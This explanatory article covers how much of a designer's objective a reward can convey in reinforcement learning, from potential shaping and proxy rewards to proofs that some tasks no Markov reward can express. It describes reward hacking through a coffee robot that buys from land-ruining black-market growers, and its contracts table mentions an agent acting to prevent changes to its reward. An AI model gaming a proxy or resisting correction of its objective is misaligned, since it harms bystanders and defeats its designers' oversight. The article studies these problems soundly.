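# How much of an intended objective a finite reward can convey

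## Rewards as messages from a designer to an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a system called an agent learns to act from a numerical score called the reward. A designer (a person or an organisation) has an objective and supplies the reward, either as a formula or by training a model to produce it. The agent then searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as it can. In the simplest arrangement, the agent has no other access to the objective, so the reward works as a message from designer to agent. The message is finite, such as a few lines of code or a set of ratings, while the objective may be far richer. Researchers in computer science, economics and psychology have tried to establish how much of the objective such a message can convey.

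Designers use rewards because it is easier to state a goal and leave the actions to a general-purpose optimiser than to specify the actions directly. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody can write out how a mobile robot should cross a cluttered room, and that most programs do nothing of interest when they run on real sensor data. Hadfield-Menell compares stating a goal for an optimiser to using a compiler, which turns a programmer's readable code into machine instructions. The comparison also explains why a better optimiser pursues a faulty goal more effectively instead of correcting it.

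### States, policies and value

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which an office coffee machine can illustrate. The machine has two states, pot empty and pot full. A state describes the present situation completely enough to predict what may come next. The machine's actions are to brew when the pot is empty, which fills it, to serve when the pot is full, which empties it, and to wait in either state. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action.

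A Markov reward attaches a number to each combination of state and action (in some versions also to the next state) and takes no account of earlier history. Let brewing earn −1, for the beans, serving +5, and waiting 0. The agent maximises the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This example uses γ = ½ to keep the arithmetic short, though experiments often use values close to 1. A machine that starts empty and alternates between brewing and serving has the return −1 + 5/2 − 1/4 + 5/8 − … = 2. The value of a policy, written J, is its expected return.

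There is a second way to reach the same number. Visit counts record the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. The brew-and-serve policy brews at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, which gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and serves at the steps between, which gives 2/3. Multiplying each count by its reward yields −1 × 4/3 + 5 × 2/3 = 2 again. In general, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set it out,

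J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a, R is the reward, and F holds the visit counts of the policy π. Mathematicians call such a sum an inner product. The visit counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, which enters only as a set of weights. Value is therefore linear in the visit counts.

| Policy, starting with an empty pot | Brew | Wait, empty | Serve | Wait, full | Value |
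|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brew, then serve, and repeat | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a coin between brewing and waiting; serve when full | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always wait | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brew once, then wait for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Real environments have too many states for a list of this kind, so designers commonly write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state or an outcome. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, gives the standard form r(s, a) = Σ wᵢφᵢ(s, a), with a weight wᵢ for each feature φᵢ. The coffee machine's reward has two features, cups served and pots brewed, with weights 5 and −1. It has no feature for electricity, so any electricity the heating plate wastes does not affect the reward.

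### Different numbers, the same ranking

The last column of the table ranks the four policies. Many other rewards produce the same ranking. For example, doubling every reward doubles every value and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. The designer gives each state an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from a state s to a next state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this doesn't change the optimal policy. Along any trajectory, the discounted additions sum to −Φ of the starting state, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. This sum is the same for every policy.

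In the coffee machine, let the full pot have potential 4 and the empty pot 0. Brewing now earns −1 + 2 = 1, serving earns 5 − 4 = 1, and waiting with a full pot earns 2 − 4 = −2. The four policies still have the values 2, 1.2, 0 and −1, although someone who read only the new rewards might conclude that the designer enjoys brewing for its own sake and values a served cup no more than brewing. Single steps in a cycle can carry a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, but no policy can raise its return by repeating the cycle to collect it.

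When the next state is random, the reward can also vary with the outcome without changing how it ranks policies, as long as its average for each state and action stays the same. This is called S′-redistribution. For example, if the machine spilt half of the cups it served, a reward of 10 for a good cup and 0 for a spilt one would have the same effect as 5 for every attempt. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, in a finite environment with known dynamics and a fixed discount, two rewards rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

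So a reward conveys an ordering of policies, and its particular numbers are largely a matter of convention. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) conclude that an agent seldom needs to identify the designer's reward uniquely, because any reward that leads to the same result in the application will do. But a reward that is numerically close to the designer's may not lead to the same result. Multiplying the coffee machine's rewards by 0.001 in one case and by −0.001 in the other gives two rewards that never differ by more than 0.01 but rank every pair of policies in opposite ways.

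Two rewards can agree on the best policy but rank the others differently. If waiting with a full pot earned 1.5 instead of 0, brew-and-serve would still be best, but brewing once and then waiting forever would rise from −1 to 0.5 and overtake the policy of always waiting. This change would not affect an agent that reliably found the best policy, but practical learning algorithms often stop at a suboptimal one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* therefore compares rewards over all the policies that a search might pass through.

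### True and proxy rewards

The true reward scores behaviour exactly as the designer values it. Designers rarely write this function down, and instead give the agent a proxy reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the step from true reward to proxy as communication, in which the designer tries to convey preferences that are too complex to specify exactly and the agent optimises an approximation.

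Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a robot that makes coffee. Its owner writes a formula that scores drinks, chiefly by taste, cost and caffeine, and the robot uses it to buy beans, choose brewing techniques and mix ingredients. The robot then finds black-market growers whose methods ruin the land. Their beans are cheap, and the savings pay for better equipment and slightly better coffee. The formula is only a proxy for what the owner wants, and it has no term for legality or environmental damage, so the robot's score rises. The true reward falls, because the better flavour does not make up for the harm. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. The robot can do this without intending harm, because it cannot observe the true reward.

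A robot that learns the reward from its owner's behavior may still get the owner's objective wrong. In another version of the story, the owner picks a drink from a menu each morning and the robot learns from these choices. The owner usually picks a rich drink, but occasionally picks a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no record of the budget, so it treats the light drinks as mistakes the owner made while half asleep and starts making rich ones every day.

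### Why proxies are incomplete

The owner could add a penalty for illegal purchases and another for calories, and would then meet the next omission. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that no amount of care brings this to an end, and they take their evidence from contracts. In economics a principal hires an agent and would ideally write a complete contingent contract, one that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such contracts are routinely impossible. Even "100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200" leaves out the hurricane that destroys the crop. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield set the known reasons for incomplete contracts beside reasons for misspecified rewards:

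| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified |
|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: the parties cannot think of every contingency | Bounded rationality: the designer overlooks something, and harmful side effects follow |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | Engineering and design cost money |
| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe the relevant fact clearly, or verify it for a court | Non-implementability: no known learning method can handle the reward |
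| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties leave gaps for a third party to fill in a dispute | The designer leaves gaps for a third party to fill |
| Strategic behaviour: one side gains by leaving a term out | Adversarial blinding (the designer hides information from the agent to improve its learning) and reward preservation (the agent acts to prevent changes to its reward) |

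Some of these rows describe failures, but others describe sensible decisions. A designer who expects to learn more later may reasonably start with a rough reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an algorithm for this approach. A person writes a proxy reward, trains an agent on it, and compares samples of the agent's behaviour with samples from a reference policy. The algorithm then corrects the reward only for the steps where the proxy was too high. In benchmark environments built to provoke reward hacking, this worked substantially better than learning a reward from comparisons alone. This kind of revision depends on somebody noticing the bad behaviour while it is still easy to correct.

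The analogy also shows that a reward lacks the implied terms that fill gaps in a contract. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The worker walks round it, although the contract does not mention vases, because law, custom and the worker's reputation supply an implied term. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock the vase over if that is the shortest path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and conjecture that any robust remedy will have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

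Human agents have interests of their own, which is the reason for paying them, whereas a machine's goal comes from its designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this difference but think it is smaller than it looks. Once the written reward departs from the intended one, the machine and the designer are pursuing different things, and economic results about divided interests become relevant. One such result is that strong incentives for measurable work draw effort away from work that is hard to measure.

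### Rewards for agents of limited ability

A designer may also choose a proxy that differs from the true reward because the difference helps the agent learn. Two rewards that rank policies alike are interchangeable for an agent that can find the best policy, but an agent with limited foresight or memory may learn well from one and hardly at all from the other. Designers have long used reward shaping to guide agents towards behaviour they have not yet found.

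Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the idea a general definition. Given an agent, a set of possible rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history, the optimal reward is the one that leads that particular agent to the highest expected fitness. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for each step on which the animal was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty.

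Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards. The best gave −0.05 when the animal was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry. This amounts to a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although thirst is not part of the fitness function. Every reward that did better than the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty mattered a good deal, because some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal neglected its food.

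Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found a starker result with a simulated bird that looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer's reward was one point per worm. The bird could not see a worm until it stood on it, and it planned as if its observations were the complete state. With the designer's reward, it ate about 0.0000086 worms per step, while a bird that moved at random ate 0.006. With a reward that put most of its weight on actions the bird had not taken recently, it ate 0.0745. An agent that kept proper track of where it had already looked ate 0.1153.

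In a companion experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A special reward helped most at intermediate planning depths. Its advantage disappeared at eight steps, where the bird could plan all the way to any worm and the designer's own reward was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the designer's own reward is optimal for unbounded agents generally.

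Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, use one reward function to evaluate behaviour on the designer's behalf and another to guide the agent. A guiding reward is fragile, however, because it fits a particular learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, confirmed by experiment that designers can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings.

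AI models now do some of this design work. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reward R that maximises S(L(E, R), I), where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, I an instruction in words, and S a score for how well the resulting behaviour follows the instruction. In its system, GPT-5 writes reward code, watches videos of the robots trained on it, and revises the code. One task asks a humanoid robot to stand behind a package and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards from numerical statistics alone, produced a reward that led the robot to throw the package there. On four humanoid tasks the two systems had comparable success rates, but GPT-4.1 judged that the newer system's robots followed the instructions more closely. Because the score S comes from another AI model's judgement,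 it is itself a proxy.

### Four questions about the message

The form of a reward can limit which objectives it expresses. Suppose the owner of the coffee robot wants a different drink from yesterday's. No Markov reward can express this unless the state includes yesterday's drink. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* poses the general problem through a character named Alice, who has a task in mind and looks for a Markov reward that conveys it. The reward hypothesis is the optimistic position that maximising a cumulative reward can capture every goal.

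A reward can leave out something that matters. A weighted sum of features could have expressed the owner's dislike of ruined land, but the formula had no feature for it.

A reward can identify the designer's objective only if it carries enough bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of a thousand equally likely objectives takes about ten bits. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one, so on average it leaves at least about five hundred objectives possible.

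A learning algorithm treats rewards as quantities to add up and maximise, but the people who supply them often have something else in mind. Booth and colleagues observed that experts tend to judge each action in each state separately, although the algorithm optimises the total. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, contrast two accounts of what a teacher expects: that the learner will maximise the rewards, or that it will take them as comments on what it has just done. In the two experiments of *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, people trained a virtual animal, and their feedback fitted the second account better. An agent could also interpret a written formula as communication. Under inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell proposed, the coffee robot would treat its formula as evidence about what the owner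 wanted among the legal purchases the owner had considered, and would be unsure how to value the black-market beans.

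## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. If the hypothesis holds, a designer can convey any objective with some reward of this form. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* tests the hypothesis for Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions, and proves that there are objectives no Markov reward can express.

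Such a test needs a description of the objective that does not mention reward, since otherwise the hypothesis would be true by definition. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues therefore separate the task that the designer, Alice, has in mind from the reward she uses to convey it to Bob, the agent.

There is much more to a task than its best policy, though researchers often equate the two. In a textbook example, a robot moves on a four-by-three grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but not whether walking straight into the fire is worse than standing at the start for ever, and most designers would have a view on that.

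Abel and colleagues consider richer descriptions of a task. Alice can name a set of acceptable policies. A reward conveys this set if the acceptable policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Alice can instead rank the policies, leaving some pairs unranked. If she cares how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does, she can rank trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. Each of these kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can convey.

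### A different drink in the afternoon

The central counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. For example, a drinks machine makes either coffee or tea once every morning and once every afternoon, and its state records only whether it is morning or afternoon. Its owner wants variety, so coffee and tea in either order is fine, but the same drink twice is not.

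Let c₁ and t₁ be the rewards for coffee and tea in the morning, and c₂ and t₂ the rewards in the afternoon. With the discount factor of ½ used earlier, a machine that starts in the morning has 4/3 expected discounted visits to the morning and 2/3 to the afternoon, whatever it serves. The four possible policies then have these values:

| Morning | Afternoon | Acceptable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
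| Coffee | Tea | Yes | 4/3 c₁ + 2/3 t₂ |
| Tea | Coffee | Yes | 4/3 t₁ + 2/3 c₂ |
| Coffee | Coffee | No | 4/3 c₁ + 2/3 c₂ |
| Tea | Tea | No | 4/3 t₁ + 2/3 t₂ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to 4/3 (c₁ + t₁) + 2/3 (c₂ + t₂), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy had a higher value than each unacceptable policy, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are always equal, so no choice of the four rewards conveys the owner's task.

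The argument also rules out the looser version of the task, because it compares only the sums. It does not depend on the specific visit counts, so changing the discount factor would not help. Abel and colleagues' full paper shows that changing how the actions move the agent between states does not help either. The same sum also shows that no Markov reward can express a ranking of two-step trajectories that puts the two varied days above the two monotonous ones.

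The failure arises because a Markov reward for serving tea in the afternoon is the same whatever the machine served that morning. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives the more familiar example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is good depends on which way the robot was already going, which cannot be determined from its position.

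The owner can still get an acceptable machine by picking one of the two policies in advance. A reward of 1 each for morning coffee and afternoon tea, and 0 for anything else, makes coffee-then-tea the only best policy. In general, a designer can give a reward of 1 for every action that agrees with a chosen deterministic policy, and any policy that departs from it in a state the chosen policy reaches will earn less. But the owner cannot leave the choice to the machine, which would matter if one of the two policies were easier to learn.

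A less demanding owner might rule out only having tea twice. A reward of 1 for coffee and 0 for tea gives two coffees a value of 2, the mixed days 4/3 and 2/3, and two teas 0, which satisfies the looser condition. No reward can satisfy the stricter condition, because giving the three acceptable policies equal values forces c₁ = t₁ and c₂ = t₂, which makes two teas worth just as much.

### A state the agent never reaches

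In the other counterexample, Alice accepts exactly one policy. Bob never leaves the starting state under this policy, but Alice also cares what he would do in the other state. A second policy differs from hers only in that other state. Bob never reaches it under either policy, so both policies have the same visit counts and every reward gives them the same value.

A designer can reasonably care about this difference even though nobody will ever observe it. For example, the owner of a factory robot wants it to stop when someone falls in front of it, even if nobody ever does. Alice can fix the problem by starting Bob in the neglected state some of the time. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* points out that random starting states need no new theory, because she can add an opening state where every action leads to one of them at random. Once the neglected state has a positive visit count,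 a reward can distinguish the two policies.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Because value is linear in the visit counts, a computer can check quickly whether a task has a suitable reward. Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

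1. Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy.
2. List the "fringe", which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state, and compute their visit counts too.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal value, and require this value to exceed that of each fringe policy by at least a margin ε.
4. Make ε as large as possible. If it is positive, the solution is a reward that conveys the task. If it is not, no such reward exists.

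For the drinks machine, the fringe consists of coffee twice and tea twice. The value of each must fall short of the acceptable value by at least ε, but the two values add up to exactly twice the acceptable value. The largest possible ε is therefore 0, and the program reports failure.

Checking only the fringe keeps the calculation small. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each has only eight neighbours that differ from it in one state. A classic result about policy improvement lets the program ignore the remaining policies. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, none of which makes it worse. If an optimal policy were unacceptable, a series of these changes from an acceptable policy to it would include a fringe policy. That is impossible, because every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable ones. So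 every optimal policy is acceptable. A series of changes from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one must then include a fringe policy, so the unacceptable policy has a lower value than the acceptable ones.

A reward can therefore pick out only a connected set of policies, meaning that any policy in the set can be turned into any other by changing its action in one state at a time, without leaving the set. The owner's two favourite policies differ in both states, so changing one into the other this way always produces an intermediate policy that gives the same drink twice in a day.

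The running time is polynomial, meaning it grows as a fixed power of the size of the input. But the input includes Alice's description of the task, which can be enormous. A complete ranking of the policies for 20 states and three actions would have about 3.5 billion entries.

The method also assumes that Alice can use any numbers as rewards. If she can use only 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward agrees with a list of comparisons between policies becomes NP-hard, at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward problem. Each reward of 0 or 1 marks a statement as false or true, and each comparison between policies enforces one clause of the puzzle, so a fast way to find the reward would also solve the puzzle quickly.

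Alice also has to know the environment. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes two environments in which Bob should take action 1 in one state and action 2 in the other. In the first environment, action 1 keeps Bob where he is and action 2 moves him to the other state. In the second, the effects are reversed. The correct behaviour therefore leads Bob to one state in the first environment and to the other in the second, so no reward that depends only on the state works in both.

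This example is weaker than it first appears, because a reward function that also depended on the action could reward Bob for the correct action in each state, and would work in both environments. The paper acknowledges this restriction and suggests that similar cases may exist for richer rewards. When Alice has a finite list of possible environments, she can combine their constraints in a single linear program to look for one reward function that works in all of them.

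### Random tasks in small environments

To estimate how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the linear program on each. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, random transitions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied these quantities in turn, along with how unpredictable the transitions were and how much the acceptable policies differed.

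In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward that conveyed them. The proportion with a suitable reward fell as the sets of acceptable policies grew larger, and most clearly as the policies in them became less alike. More tasks had a suitable reward under the looser condition than the strict one. Abel and colleagues conclude that the failures are not limited to contrived cases, though they warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

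Randomly chosen sets of policies are a harsh test of what a reward can express. Two policies drawn at random from 81 differ in exactly one state only a tenth of the time, and no reward can single out the other pairs because they are not connected. Designers seldom want two unrelated policies without also accepting the policies in between. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks, but it is a poor guide to how often a designer will run into one.

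In a further experiment on the grid with the fire, the robot slipped sideways on 35% of its moves, and the acceptable set contained two very cautious policies. Next to the fire, these policies steer the robot at right angles to its intended route, so that it moves along the route only when it slips. Abel and colleagues trained the standard Q-learning algorithm in 50 runs of 250 episodes each. With the reward from the linear program, it soon learned one of the cautious policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on behaviour that differed slightly from both.

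The usual reward expresses a different objective, which does not make it a bad reward. The designed reward also had a speed advantage because it already contained detailed knowledge of which behaviour was acceptable.

### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask which conditions an objective must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They also object to defining a task by its acceptable policies. Working out how to reach a goal is a large part of intelligence, and if the designer has already worked out which policies are acceptable, the agent has little left to do except carry one out.

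They start instead from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. These preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which histories can occur. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the designer finds the histories it produces at least as good as the other's. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this as a natural way to connect preferences over histories with preferences over policies, though only one of several possible ways.

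Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward expresses the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
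| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a fixed factor for that step, between 0 and 1 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the first four axioms are equivalent to the existence of a utility function u that gives each history a number and ranks gambles by their average utility. The fifth axiom gives this function the shape of a discounted sum. Write t·A for the history A with the step t in front of it. The axiom then amounts to

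u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

Now let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step t on its own. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A).

This is the discounted return built up one step at a time, with r as the Markov reward. The discount can vary from step to step, so the result also covers tasks that end and tasks without discounting. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean, which checks proofs by computer.

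The fifth axiom is a strong condition. The drinks machine has four possible steps (coffee or tea, morning or afternoon), so giving each step a reward and a discount factor takes eight numbers. If the owner's preferences satisfy the axioms, these eight numbers are enough to rank histories of any length, including more than a million sequences of ten steps. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for finding the numbers from the owner's preferences over one-step and two-step histories and gambles between them. If the preferences violate the fifth axiom, no such set of rewards and discount factors reproduces the ranking.

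The owner who wants variety violates this axiom. After a morning coffee, tea is better than coffee, so the equation requires tea to have a higher utility than coffee when considered alone. After a morning tea, coffee is better, so the equation requires the opposite, and the two requirements contradict each other. Bowling and colleagues attribute all the counterexamples in which the right action depends on behaviour elsewhere to violations of this axiom.

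Alice's task, which concerns a state the agent never reaches, doesn't violate any of the five axioms. It instead contradicts the assumption that links preferences over policies to preferences over histories. Two policies that differ only in the unreached state produce the same histories, so a designer whose preferences concern histories has no reason to prefer either. Bowling and colleagues' definition of a goal therefore excludes the task, and a designer who cares what an agent would have done in that state will find the definition too narrow.

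*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the reward hypothesis axiomatically, and uses the axioms to distinguish pursuing objectives from the open-ended process of evolution.

### Adding memory to the state

The owner of the drinks machine can easily fix this by having the state record what the machine served that morning. The afternoon then splits into two states, "afternoon after coffee" and "afternoon after tea". A reward of 1 for serving tea after coffee or coffee after tea, and 0 for everything else, is Markov in this larger set of states. A policy now specifies three actions, so there are eight policies. The four that produce a varied day have value 2/3, and the other four have value 0.

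The same method works for the robot on its circuit, whose state needs to include its direction of travel. Bowling and colleagues describe the general form as a finite-state machine, a device that has a fixed number of memory settings and updates its current setting after each step. The machine runs alongside the environment, and when the state includes the machine's current setting, a reward that depended on history becomes Markov. *Rewarding Behaviors* automates the construction. The designer attaches rewards to conditions on past events, written in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "previously" and "since". An algorithm then works out what the state must record.

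Memory does not help a reward control what a machine would do in states it never reaches, and it can create more such states. Suppose the owner also demands that a machine that always begins with coffee be ready to follow tea with coffee. This machine never reaches an afternoon that follows tea, so no reward can enforce the demand unless the machine sometimes starts in that state.

With unlimited memory, a reward can express any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues define this reward as the change in utility from each new step, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so an agent that maximises reward pursues exactly what the designer wants. If the state includes the full history, the reward is also Markov.

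In this form, the reward hypothesis is true for every designer who satisfies the four classical axioms, but the result has little practical use. The reward is just the designer's utility function split across time steps, and may be as long and as hard to write down. The agent also cannot learn about a state by returning to it, because its history grows with every step and no state ever recurs. Abel and colleagues give the rapid growth in the number of possible histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

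A useful repair therefore needs a small memory that holds the information the task depends on. The drinks machine needed only one extra item. It would need a record of many more servings if its owner wanted no drink repeated within a week, and a running total for the owner with a weekly calorie budget. Each independent item multiplies the number of states, so a record of ten earlier choices between coffee and tea has 1,024 possible settings.

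Enlarging the state makes the hypothesis hold for these tasks, but the designer must then choose the right state as well as the right numbers. That choice requires knowing which parts of the past matter, which is knowledge about the objective. An owner who forgets to record the morning's drink has left out something relevant, much like one who writes a formula without a term for environmental damage.

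Abel and colleagues suggest using the linear program to detect when a state contains too little information for the task. If Alice lists the policies she would accept and the program finds no reward that expresses them, she learns before training that something may be missing from the state. She still has to work out what to add, and she can run the program only if she already knows how the environment works and which policies are acceptable. A designer who is using reinforcement learning because nobody knows in detail what good behaviour looks like cannot supply such a list.

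The designer can keep a record of what the drinks machine served that morning and use it to calculate the reward, without including it in the machine's state. Coffee-then-tea and tea-then-coffee will still receive more reward than the alternatives, and a search that tried out whole policies would find one of them. But many learning algorithms assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action. They couldn't account for the reward for afternoon tea changing whenever the machine served a different drink in the morning. Including the record in the machine's state solves this, but gives the machine more states to learn about.

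### Objections that memory does not answer

Some doubts about the reward hypothesis concern the classical axioms, and enlarging the state does not resolve them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that anyone who writes a Markov reward forces the objective to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. One of these, completeness, requires the designer to either prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, which is different from being unable to compare them. Some philosophers hold that values such as happiness and justice cannot be compared, or that a walk on the beach and a breakfast have no common measure. A designer who cannot compare two outcomes can still write a reward, but only by making up a rate at which to trade one for the other.

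Independence has long been the most disputed of the four. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, it requires them also to prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. The economist Maurice Allais constructed choices between gambles in which many people violate independence, often because they value certainty for its own sake.

Bowling and colleagues reply that giving up independence can also mean giving up a weaker principle it implies, that the best way to continue from some point should not depend on pasts that never happened. A designer willing to reject independence may still find this principle hard to give up, yet some popular ways of handling several objectives violate both.

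Experiments show that human behaviour often departs from the axioms, but the theorem only requires the axioms to hold for the goal a person would state on reflection. This answers the objection that people are not rational in the way the axioms require, but it doesn't help a designer whose considered goals still conflict.

The fifth axiom has a more practical justification. Abel and Ho observe that Markov rewards support dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. In their view, researchers have arguably chosen the rules for combining rewards to keep this calculation simple. A designer who uses a Markov reward gets an objective that existing algorithms can pursue efficiently, but accepts limits on what the reward can express. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*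 (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that call for avoiding risk, and those that concern what the agent could do.

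## What replacing the single reward with a richer formalism gains

A designer whose objective does not fit a Markov reward can enlarge the state, as the owner of the drinks machine did, or replace the single reward. Alternatives include several rewards with a rule for combining them, a formula in logic, and a direct ranking of behaviours. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which tasks in three large families a single Markov reward can express. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares seventeen ways of stating an objective.

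Both papers treat a task as a ranking of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, because learning algorithms often don't reach the best policy.

### Several objectives at once

Suppose a drinks machine serves two colleagues, one who drinks only coffee and one who drinks only tea. The machine has one state and two actions, serving coffee and serving tea. Coffee gives the first colleague a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and tea does the reverse. The owner wants the worse-off colleague to do as well as possible, and so ranks policies by the smaller of the two colleagues' values, J₁ and J₂. The last column below gives each policy's value under a single reward of a for coffee and b for tea, with a discount factor of ½.

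| Policy | J₁ | J₂ | Smaller value | Value under a single reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2a |
| Toss a coin for each cup | 1 | 1 | 1 | a + b |
| Always tea | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2b |

The owner ranks the coin-tossing policy above the other two. But a + b is the average of 2a and 2b, so it can't exceed both. If a equals b, coin-tossing is optimal, but so is every other policy.

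Memory does not solve the problem. If the state recorded whether the machine had served its first cup, a reward could make "coffee first, then tea for ever" the only best policy, and that policy also gives each colleague a value of 1. But no reward could produce the whole ranking, because the visit counts of the coin-tossing policy lie halfway between those of the two extreme policies, and so its value does too.

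Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a single Markov reward reproduces a ranking based on the values J₁ to Jₖ, then some weighted sum of the k original rewards also reproduces it. The ranking depends only on these values, so two policies that agree on all of them must also have the same value under the single reward. All the values are linear in the visit counts, and a linear function that stays constant whenever k others do is a weighted sum of those others. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of a group's members.

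The theorem rules out several natural ways of combining rewards:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | Why no weighted sum matches it |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | By the smallest of the values | An even split can beat both extremes |
| LexMax | By the first value, using the second only to break ties, and so on | A large gain on the second reward outweighs a small enough loss on the first |
| MaxSat | By how many values reach their targets | Progress short of a target, or beyond it, earns nothing |
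| ConSat | By the first value until it reaches a target, and by the second from then on | The first reward stops counting at the target |

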